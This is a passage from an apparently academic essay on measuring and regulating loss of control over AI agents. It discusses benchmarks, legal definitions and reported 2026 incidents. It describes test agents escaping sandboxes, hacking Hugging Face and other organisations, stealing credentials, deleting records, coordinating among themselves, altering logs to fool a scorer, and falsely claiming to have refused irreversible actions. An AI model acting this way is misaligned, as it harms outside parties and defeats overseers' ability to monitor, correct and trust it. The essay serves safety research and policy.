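| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In the shop tasks, Mistral scores higher than Kimi when only the end result counts, but lower when violations count too. A company that required success in at least half of its shop conversations would accept all three agents under the first score and only GPT-5 under the second. The gap between the two scores is even larger for reliability. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts in 58% of shop tasks, but did so without any violation in only 24%.

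GPT-5 also judged violations, including its own. The researchers checked all 131 airline successes that it had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. False positives are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the check did not measure how many violations the judge missed. The stricter score also leaves out the opposite case, in which an agent does everything properly and the task still fails.

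In the airline setting, false statements about policy or data made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 65% of Kimi's and 55% of Mistral's. A customer who is told a wrong rule may be worse off even when the final booking database is correct, so checking the database can't detect the harm. But the score gives a misquoted price the same weight as an action the company forbids, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk.

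### Failed attempts and irreversible actions

Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer database and gets an error message. *StepSafe* (2026) would label the run unsafe because it counts attempts at irreversible operations even if they fail. *Workerville* (2026) would record no destructive operation because it counts only changes that take effect. The *Workerville* rule measures damage, while the *StepSafe* rule gives more information about what the agent might do next time, when the deletion could succeed.

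*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tests agents that operate phones at the moment when their next action decides whether the situation stays safe. An agent that takes the safe action and one that can't work the interface may both cause no harm, but only the first has shown judgement, so harm alone is not enough to evaluate them. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), by contrast, some agents carried out irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused, so anyone who read only the last message would think they had behaved well.

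Tests that separate reversible from irreversible actions are still rare. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that the benchmarks it examined count a payment, deletion or external message as correct if it completes the task, even if the agent's authority for it later turns out to be out of date. None checks whether the agent kept what is needed to undo the action.

Some researchers have started to build such distinctions into their systems. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing in the outside world, those with an exact inverse, and those that are impossible or too burdensome to undo. It leaves out the time an agent spends, since reversing an action can't restore that time. An assessor who counts time without control would include it in the loss.

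*POLAR* (2026) uses a finer scale. An action with an exact inverse gets full credit for reversibility, and one that can only be compensated gets less, depending on how much is lost. An action reversible only within some bound, such as a cancellation deadline, gets credit only while the bound holds. Actions that use something up for good or have effects outside the system get none. POLAR then searches for a way back through the whole sequence of actions and reports both a pass-or-fail result and a cumulative loss. Reporting both seems wise, because a long series of small, compensable losses could pass and still add up to a large loss.

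### What the designers decide in advance

These experiments can show how much a verdict depends on the loss, but the reasons for choosing one loss over another have to come from outside the experiment. In the box task, the safe route is better only because the hidden score deducts 10 points for a cornered box. If it deducted 1 point, the short route would score 44 and beat the safe route's 43. A shop that cared only about correct orders could reasonably prefer Mistral to Kimi.

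We also can't learn from these experiments how long a societal loss of control would last, because their designers decide how recovery works. The grid worlds reset after at most 100 steps and the simulated robots after ten seconds. Wachi and colleagues explicitly assume that their emergency stop always returns the agent to a safe starting point, whatever state it is in, but people who had lost control of an AI system could not count on having such a stop.

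## Incidents in which control of AI systems was lost and regained

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not notice for more than a week. People eventually stopped the agents and repaired the systems, so the episode was a lapse. Unlike lapses in a simulator, it happened in the real world, which nobody could reset afterwards.

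### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first signs of trouble came in May. An agent in a training run left a note for other agents on 12 May, and agents reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An internal team saw some of this, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not grasp its significance.

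On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the test, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff took the service offline, had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

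The intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems ran from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran commands on 41 of its servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. The two companies compared evidence and connected the cases on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

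An outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, supports the outline of OpenAI's account. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. They found that activity peaked on 11 July and had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July, which fits OpenAI's dates. But they spent only six days at OpenAI and did not check its report, so the figures of 41 servers and four repositories come from OpenAI and were not independently confirmed by this investigation.

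### When the lapse began and ended

For a single episode that is already over, the probabilities in the five measures become a yes or no. People were in control again by August, so the end-state measure records no failure if the horizon is any later date. The ever-lost measure records a failure if the episode counts as a loss of control.

Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. If "control is absent" means that people could not stop the system if they tried, OpenAI arguably never lost control, because it could have halted the test on any day. OpenAI itself writes of the *possibility* of loss-of-control incidents. California took the other view in a lawsuit it filed in November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.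 No court has yet examined that allegation. People who can stop a system may not do so if they don't know they need to, so it seems better to require that someone who can stop the system also knows what it is doing, and by that standard OpenAI lost control.

The duration is harder to settle. Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report. The last action at Hugging Face, at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, comes from Hugging Face's own reconstruction, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The table gives the length of the lapse in days for three possible starts and five possible ends:

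| Clock stops | Starts 26 May, with the first unauthorised internet access | Starts 8 July, when agents regained access after the repairs | Starts 11 July, with the first data from a Hugging Face server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July, activity at Hugging Face ended | 47.8 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 19 July, alert at OpenAI | 53.7 | 11.5 | 8.3 |
| 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test | 54.0 | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| 20 July, OpenAI made the connection | 54–55 | 12–13 | 9–10 |
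| 29 July, OpenAI shut down one more version of the model | 63–64 | 21–22 | 18–19 |

The shortest answer is 2.4 days and the longest is about 64. The shortest fits Hugging Face, whose security team cut the agents off on 13 July, but not OpenAI, because agents kept working inside OpenAI's own network for another six days.

Dating the recovery of control to the alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, is also too early, because agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters over the next five hours. OpenAI began stopping the test at 17:37. The most defensible estimate of how long OpenAI lacked control is therefore about 12 days, from the renewed internet access on 8 July to this first effective action against the agents. If control requires understanding, the period ends on 20 July, because nobody at OpenAI knew before then that its agents had been inside Hugging Face.

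With a seven-day grace period, the 2.4-day intrusion would not count as a failure, but the 11.7-day lapse would. If the grace period is random and averages 30 days, the chance that an incident outlasts it is about 8% for 2.4 days, 32% for 11.7 days and 83% for 54 days.

A start in May raises a further problem, because the repairs in early July interrupted the agents' access for about three days. If access was otherwise continuous, there were two spells of about 39 and 12 days. A grace period of 45 days would excuse both, but not an unbroken spell of 54 days. A cumulative allowance of 45 days would excuse neither, since they total about 51 days. Restarting the grace period after a failed repair seems too lenient here, because the agents got round the repair in less than two days.

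All these times depend on records that some of the agents were trying to change. Wijk and colleagues found alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes were small, and where agents explained them, their stated aim was to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. Still, an assessor who computes a loss from logs should store those logs where the agents can't access them.

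### What people could not restore

Hugging Face and OpenAI both regained control of their systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the affected credentials. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and began rebuilding the cluster they had taken over.

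OpenAI can delete every copy of the four repositories that it finds, but it can't prove that none is left. Agents also placed some private data in public datasets, where other people could have copied it. In the three-state model, "someone outside the company has had this code" is an absorbing state, and a world can enter it during a temporary lapse in control.

A disclosed credential falls somewhere in between. Its owner cannot make it secret again but can revoke it to prevent further use, though this does not undo what someone has already done with it. In its July updates, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read what was there.

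The lasting damage was small this time. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. An end-state loss that includes lasting damage would count those datasets and the copied code, but not the 12 days without control. If the agents had entered a hospital's systems instead, they could have been out of control for just as long and done far more lasting damage, so neither the duration nor the damage can be used as a measure of the other.

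Some of what remains after an incident can also make the next lapse more likely. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model used material left by the earlier agents to regain administrator access. The models themselves may also be affected. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to that model. An end-state assessment in mid-June would have missed this if it had covered only who controlled which system.

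### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic added a fourth in a longer assessment on 9 September. In every case the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

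The model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It then used credentials from one of them to access a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

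These cases get the same verdicts as OpenAI's under the end-state and ever-lost measures. They also had lasting effects, since nobody can take back the copied data, and the deleted records are gone unless the company had a backup.

The incidents took place in seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If those hours match the elapsed time, no lapse within a single run lasted longer than about a day and a half. But the earliest of the first three incidents occurred in April, at least 85 days before Anthropic identified them on 24 July. The fourth occurred in January and was discovered in August, at least 182 days later.

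| | OpenAI, from 8 July | Anthropic's earliest case, from January |
|---|---|---|
| Until the activity stopped | About 12 days | At most about 1.5 days |
| Until the company noticed | 11.5 days | At least 182 days |

OpenAI's lapse was longer when measured by how long the agents were active, but Anthropic's was much longer when measured by how long it took someone to notice. Active time is the better measure for harm that builds up while the agents work. Time to detection shows how long a company could have gone on believing that its controls worked. A regulator would need to specify which measure a limit refers to, or a company could meet the limit by choosing the measure that gives the shorter time.

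Anthropic's staff did not regain control in the usual sense either, since they learned of the incidents only after the runs were over. The software registry's own security system removed the malicious package. The research model stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real. Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was real, but carried on. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the incidents.

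Understanding the incidents took longer still. In July Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September it had concluded that the models had misread evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. An outside investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, was still to come. An assessor who treats an incident as over only when people understand it may have to reopen it if they change their minds.

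### A warning, or one lapse among many

OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot". On this reading, a lapse that people survive leads to repairs that make a worse one less likely, much as an insurer can raise its premiums after a brief deficit. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models during tests of this kind, and it found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas in June they let the test continue.

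Anthropic might not have found its own incidents without OpenAI's disclosure. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes Anthropic made in the month after reporting them. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The lower rate is an improvement, but it would still be unacceptable outside a simulation.

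A less reassuring interpretation is that lapses are common and that one may eventually be permanent. The repairs made in early July failed within two days. California's complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of the more than 80 incidents, though IBTimes UK notes that this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. The complaint also alleges that another agent escaped its test environment on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened.

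If that allegation is true, the September episode counts as a failure equal to July's under the ever-lost measure, but it was roughly 140 times shorter than the 12 days in July. The evidence that detection is getting faster is therefore better than the evidence that lapses are becoming rarer.

Lapses can become more frequent even as repairs make safeguards better. If the repairs halve the chance of a lapse in each test but companies run four times as many tests, the expected number of lapses doubles. The overall risk of an unrecovered loss then falls only if the repairs also cut the chance of failing to recover from each lapse by more than half.

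### From recovered cases to an unrecovered one

The Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's four incidents make five lapses, all of which ended. Suppose that each lapse has the same chance p of never ending, independently of the others. The probability that all five end is then

(1 − p)^5

If p is the probability that a loss of control is never recovered, the chance of recovering from all five losses is still 5% when p is 45%. By the usual statistical standard, five recoveries rule out only values of p above about 45%. Eighty recoveries would lower that bound to 3.7%, and 299 would lower it to 1%. Even with p at 1%, the chance of at least one unrecovered loss rises from about 5% over five losses to 55% over 80.

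The assumption that every lapse has the same p is also doubtful, because these five had features that made recovery easier. All of them happened in tests, where each agent works on a task for a limited time. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face weakened on 12 July partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators the researchers had identified. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. A high recovery rate in such cases is weak evidence that people could regain control of a system that runs without an end date, and even weaker evidence for one that is trying to stop them.

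Near misses reveal more about the steps that lead to a loss. They show how a lapse began, which alerts people ignored and how long detection took. Researchers can also replay part of an incident many times to see how often it ends the same way. When Anthropic did this with the research model that had stopped by itself, the model continued its attack in most replays, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

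Replays were also useful in a separate British test, in which Mythos 5 tried and failed to plant malicious code in a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. A count of successful attacks would have left out this case. But replays can't show how often people would have noticed the attack and stopped it in time.

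Estimating how often lapses occur also requires knowing how many runs there were. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs and missed the January incident. Its second covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity, which is reassuring about those transcripts, as far as the search could detect such cases. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training data to learn how often similar incidents occur. Legal duties to report incidents could also help.

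Even better counts would underrepresent unrecovered losses. A system may escape permanently because nobody notices, and after a large enough loss, nobody may be alive or free to report it. Suppose that 10% of lapses are never recovered, and that people report every recovered lapse but only a tenth of the unrecovered ones. Unrecovered lapses would then make up about 1% of reports. If nobody could report an unrecovered lapse, every report would describe a recovery, whatever the true value of p.

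## Permanence in laws, company policies and expert reports

Laws, company policies and expert reports define loss of control differently. Some cover only losses that people can't easily reverse, some cover any loss, and others cover only losses that do enough harm. OpenAI's 12 days without control in July 2026 therefore count under some of these texts but not others.

### "No clear path to regaining control"

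Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned a series of expert reports on general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of tasks. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), defined loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) changed that last condition to "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

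The 2026 wording is wider in one respect. Suppose an AI system has taken over the computers that run a country's ports, and engineers know they can remove it by replacing every machine, at a cost of $50 billion. The 2025 wording arguably excludes this case because there is a clear path to removing the system, but the 2026 wording covers it because of the cost.

In another respect, the new wording is narrower. Suppose a system copies itself onto unknown servers, and after two days a researcher finds a free way to disable it. The 2025 definition would cover those two days, because it depends on what people know at the time and nobody yet had a clear path to regaining control. The 2026 definition would not, because it depends on what recovery would actually take.

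The change may have been meant only to clarify the earlier wording. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, had noted that this wording left open whether a very difficult and costly recovery would count.

Neither definition mentions time. The 2026 definition sets a threshold on the cost of recovery, which is different from both the length of a lapse and the recovery rate r. It would cover a rogue system that people removed within a day at ruinous expense, but not one that went unnoticed for a year and was then stopped with a single command.

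*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 definition because it limits loss of control to catastrophic and existential risks. The paper classifies incidents by the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It treats the impossible cases as locked in indefinitely, with outcomes ranging from dystopias to the complete marginalization of humanity.

A loss of control can be permanent without being a disaster, so that limit does not follow from the wording. The *International AI Safety Report* gave the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without collapsing the internet. An earlier edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), also concluded that an irreversible loss of control over some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic".

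Bengio and colleagues focus on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. They mention passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions, mainly to distinguish it from active loss. Their analysis therefore largely excludes the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if it might be permanent.

An international group of scientists took a broader view in two lists of research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) used the "no clear path" wording, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) kept it. The 2026 edition explicitly includes cases where people passively cede control and AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

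In the same document, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that a model's risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" once its developer releases the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The developer then permanently loses control over who runs the model, even if each user can still switch off their own copy.

### European and American law

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code defines loss of control as the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition does not require the loss to be permanent, so a lapse of an hour could count.

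Stix and colleagues point out that a literal reading would even cover an AI agent deleting a company's database against instructions, which has already happened. They reject this reading because the code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

The code's rules of interpretation support them. In cases of doubt, signatories should read the list of risks in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. But this excludes minor lapses, not all short ones, so an hour without control would still qualify if it stopped payments across Europe.

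Under the code, each provider writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a model fails them, the provider has to add safeguards and assess the model again. In principle, one provider could set a limit on permanent loss of control and another on any loss of control, even temporary, so they could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Permanence appears explicitly in the rules on reporting. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Only disruption of infrastructure has to be irreversible to count. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, providers have two days to report such a disruption and five days to report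 a serious cybersecurity breach.

The two-day rule is hard to apply. Few disruptions are strictly irreversible, since engineers eventually restore the power or build a new plant. Even if a disruption is irreversible, the provider may not know that after two days. A strict reading of "irreversible" would exclude a three-week blackout, although the blackout would probably count anyway because of the deaths or damage it caused. A duty to report any serious disruption that lasts longer than a set time would be easier to follow, and would be a grace-period measure.

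A cybersecurity breach does not have to be irreversible to qualify. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face plausibly would, whether or not the companies later regained control.

Under the code, signatories should also keep track of relevant information before a serious incident happens, because it may otherwise be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of the incident. Evaluating a trajectory-level loss requires this kind of running record, which the end state may not preserve.

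California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets two thresholds, neither of which depends on whether the harm is permanent. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.

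A developer must therefore report a five-minute lapse that injures one person, but not a year-long lapse that injures nobody, unless the longer lapse meets another part of the definition. For example, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The threshold for a catastrophe also applies only to single incidents, so a thousand lapses that each cause $10 million in damage would not meet it, even though they add up to $10 billion. Harm that accumulates slowly, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, could grow large before any one event exceeded the threshold.

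Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

The broadest definition comes from a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. Stix and colleagues quote the bill's list of cases, which begins with an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, this wording would include a coding assistant that ignores one instruction.

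### Three degrees of loss of control

To make the term "loss of control" more usable for policymakers, Stix and colleagues examined what researchers describe when they use it. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost.

They placed these 12 on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They then distinguished three degrees:

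| Degree | What it covers | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that is easy to contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is difficult but possible to contain | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Damage of the greatest severity that is also permanent | 4 |

All four strict scenarios end in human extinction. The bounded scenarios are two engineered pandemics, two disruptions of critical infrastructure, a war, an economic disruption, a cybersecurity incident and the manipulation of people. In one bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical computer systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but recovery is slow.

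The line between deviation and bounded loss comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses (about $1.4 billion adjusted for inflation). Stix and colleagues do not count anything below this line as loss of control. By their standard, the Hugging Face intrusion was almost certainly only a deviation, despite how long the lapse lasted.

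Persistence combines how hard it is to stop the AI system with how hard it is to stop the harmful process it started. It does not measure how long a lapse lasts or whether the damage is permanent. Stix and colleagues compare this to halting a row of falling dominoes, as opposed to standing the fallen ones up again. If a system deletes the only copy of a database in one second, persistence is low because there is nothing left to interrupt, even though the data are permanently lost.

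They used economic cost as a proxy for both axes. Events tend to cost more when they hurt more people, and studies of blackouts, heatwaves and recessions suggest that they also cost more when they last longer. But the scenarios contained too little detail to estimate persistence separately, so each one has the same dollar figure on both axes. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph really has only one dimension. The score on each axis is

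100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

A cost of $1.4 billion scores 62, and $550 trillion, the highest estimate, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points.

The proxy fails when cost and duration diverge. A war between automated weapons that lasted an hour and caused $10 trillion in damage would score 88 for persistence. A century in which machines governed against people's wishes while the economy flourished might have no economic cost and therefore register no persistence. Stix and colleagues accept that the proxy may be imperfect but consider the two axes roughly equivalent for their 12 scenarios. Even if they are right, a regulator could not use the graph to distinguish a brief but expensive lapse from one that lasted much longer and cost little.

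They left out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method. This omission matters most for the strict category. In principle, that category covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which would include a permanent dictatorship, but extinction is its only example. The graph omits the clearest case of permanent loss of control, in which humanity survives in comfort but can never again direct its AI systems.

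Stix and colleagues also infer that small events are not loss of control, since none of the concrete scenarios fell below the $1.4 billion line. This inference seems logically weak to me.

Researchers write about the dangers that worry them most, so the absence of minor cases from their scenarios is weak evidence about whether minor cases belong to the same kind. The paper accepts that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

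### Harm that is instantaneous or irremediable

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the risks the company tracks most closely. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI based the criteria partly on a similar framework by Meta.

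Harm meets the last criterion if people feel it immediately, or if it is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". One of the two is enough:

| | Feasible remedy | No feasible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People feel the harm at once | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| The harm develops slowly | Does not qualify | Qualifies |

A cyberattack that caused $300 billion in damage within a day would qualify even if companies had repaired everything a year later. An end-state loss evaluated after the repairs would miss it. The same damage would not qualify if AI-assisted fraud caused it over ten years and banks could have stopped it with better checks.

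The criterion leaves out slow harm that could feasibly be repaired, even if no one repairs it. A plausible reason is that people have time to respond to such harm, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that those who profit from AI may block a remedy.

Slow harm can also be permanent even if people could have prevented it. Suppose a faulty medical AI system leads to thousands of deaths over ten years, and doctors could have prevented most of them by checking its advice. A literal reading of the criterion excludes those deaths because they were not inevitable, even though nobody can reverse them.

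A risk that fails the criterion may still be unacceptable, but it stays out of the group with the strictest rules. That group covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

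OpenAI does not track loss of control as its own category. It tracks self-improvement, partly because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could be irremediable. It puts the ability to replicate and resist shutdown in a second group, for risks that need more research.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. It does not use the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion to choose which risks to cover. Loss of control is now a separate category, with almost the same definition as in the EU code, and severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

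OpenAI still uses the older framework, so an event can count under one framework but not the other. A system that evaded its developer for a week and caused $5 billion in repairable damage would exceed the threshold in the newer framework but fall far short of the hundreds of billions in the older one.

The newer framework's three tiers for loss of control describe what a model can do, not how long people would be without control. In the highest tier, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control. One of the examples bears on permanence, since a model that can gain resources despite active countermeasures would be hard to remove. However, OpenAI lists the scale and probability of harm and the strength of its safeguards as factors in deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, but doesn't list duration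 or reversibility.

Google DeepMind takes a similar approach, according to Stix and colleagues. Its 2025 policy includes assessing capabilities that could help an AI system "undermine human control". That phrase covers both temporary and permanent losses of control.

### Limited, justified and modifiable risk

The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that the risk remaining after all safety measures is acceptable. *Acceptable Misalignment* points out that the Act does not fully define "acceptable", and that a widely used US government framework leaves the definition to organisations, regulators and communities. For robots that keep learning after deployment, the paper proposes that the remaining risk be limited and justified, and that its assessment be open to revision.

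To judge whether a risk is limited, assessors should consider its likelihood and severity, how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether people can reverse them, what resources the system has, and whether small risks could add up to a serious one. This list is fuller than any of the official definitions and includes features of both the trajectory and the end state.

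The paper holds that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, but that fairly frequent failures may be tolerable if they are contained and easy to repair. This favours policy A in the earlier example, with its frequent short lapses and 0.1% chance of permanent loss, over policy B, with its rare lapses and 1% chance. Read literally, though, the principle would rule out both policies, along with any robot that had any chance of killing someone. A regulator would still have to decide what chance of permanent loss to accept.

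Whether a risk is justified depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation. A technology may sell well or even have majority support only because the people in danger lack information or alternatives. Permanent loss of control is especially hard to justify because most of the people who would live with it have not been born and can't agree to it.

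"Modifiable" describes the assessment, not the outcome. The paper's example is playground equipment that seemed safe until hotter summers made it burn children. Engineers could then change their assessment and replace the equipment. People can also change their assessment after an irreversible harm, but this helps only with later decisions.

After a permanent loss of control, people might conclude that the deployment was a mistake but have no way to stop it. Modifiability has practical value only if someone can act on that conclusion, so a policy that risks permanent loss of control also endangers one of the conditions that make the policy acceptable. A temporary loss of control suspends that condition while it lasts, so it still matters somewhat even if control is later restored.

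*Acceptable Misalignment* recommends introducing robots in stages so that assessments can be revised. Developers first test what a robot can do and which settings suit it, then try it in public places, and only then allow it in private ones. They can stop or change course at each stage. Like the reversible trial discussed earlier, this approach works only if people can withdraw the robot when they need to. It also depends on problems appearing while they are still small, since later stages can't correct a failure that is permanent the first time it happens.

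### Which losses would count

Three invented cases make the texts easier to compare. In the short lapse, people lose control of an AI system for a day, nobody is hurt, and regaining control costs little. In the long lapse, they lose control for a year, the system seriously injures ten people and causes $50 billion in damage, and removing the system is extremely costly. In the permanent loss, people never regain control but remain healthy and prosperous.

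| Text | Short lapse | Long lapse | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | No, if the way back was clear | If there was no clear way back | Yes |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Yes | Yes, but the analysis concentrates on active loss |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | No, if the way back was clear | If there was no clear way back | Yes, and the 2026 edition includes gradual loss |
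| EU code of practice | Literally yes, but probably too minor | Yes | Probably, if the effect on the market is large |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | No | Yes, because of the injuries and damage | Only if one of the listed harms follows |
| California's SB 53, reportable incidents | Usually no | Yes, because of the injuries | Only if it causes injury or meets another part of the definition |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the system disobeys or subverts oversight |
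| Stix and colleagues | No, a deviation | Yes, bounded | Strict in principle, but they exclude disempowerment |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | No | No, too little harm | No, without severe harm |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Fits the definition, but too little harm | Yes | Fits the definition, but may involve too little harm |
| *Acceptable Misalignment* | Tolerable if contained and justified | Unlikely to be acceptable | Not acceptable merely because it is improbable |

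In both the EU and California, AI developers may have to report a lapse even if it has been repaired, and separate rules cover larger risks. Under the EU code, providers must report serious incidents and reduce any unacceptable systemic risk. California requires a report after a single injury, while its rules on catastrophic risk start at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Those rules require developers to plan and disclose, but do not prohibit any given level of risk. OpenAI's own commitment to halt development at the "Critical" level is the closest thing to a prohibition.

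Separate thresholds make sense because they allow for reports on repaired lapses, which show how often people lose control and how they regain it, without requiring a ban on every system that might fail briefly. But most of these reporting duties begin only when someone is hurt or something is damaged, so a regulator might never hear of a harmless lapse that ended by luck, even if the next one was likely to cause harm.
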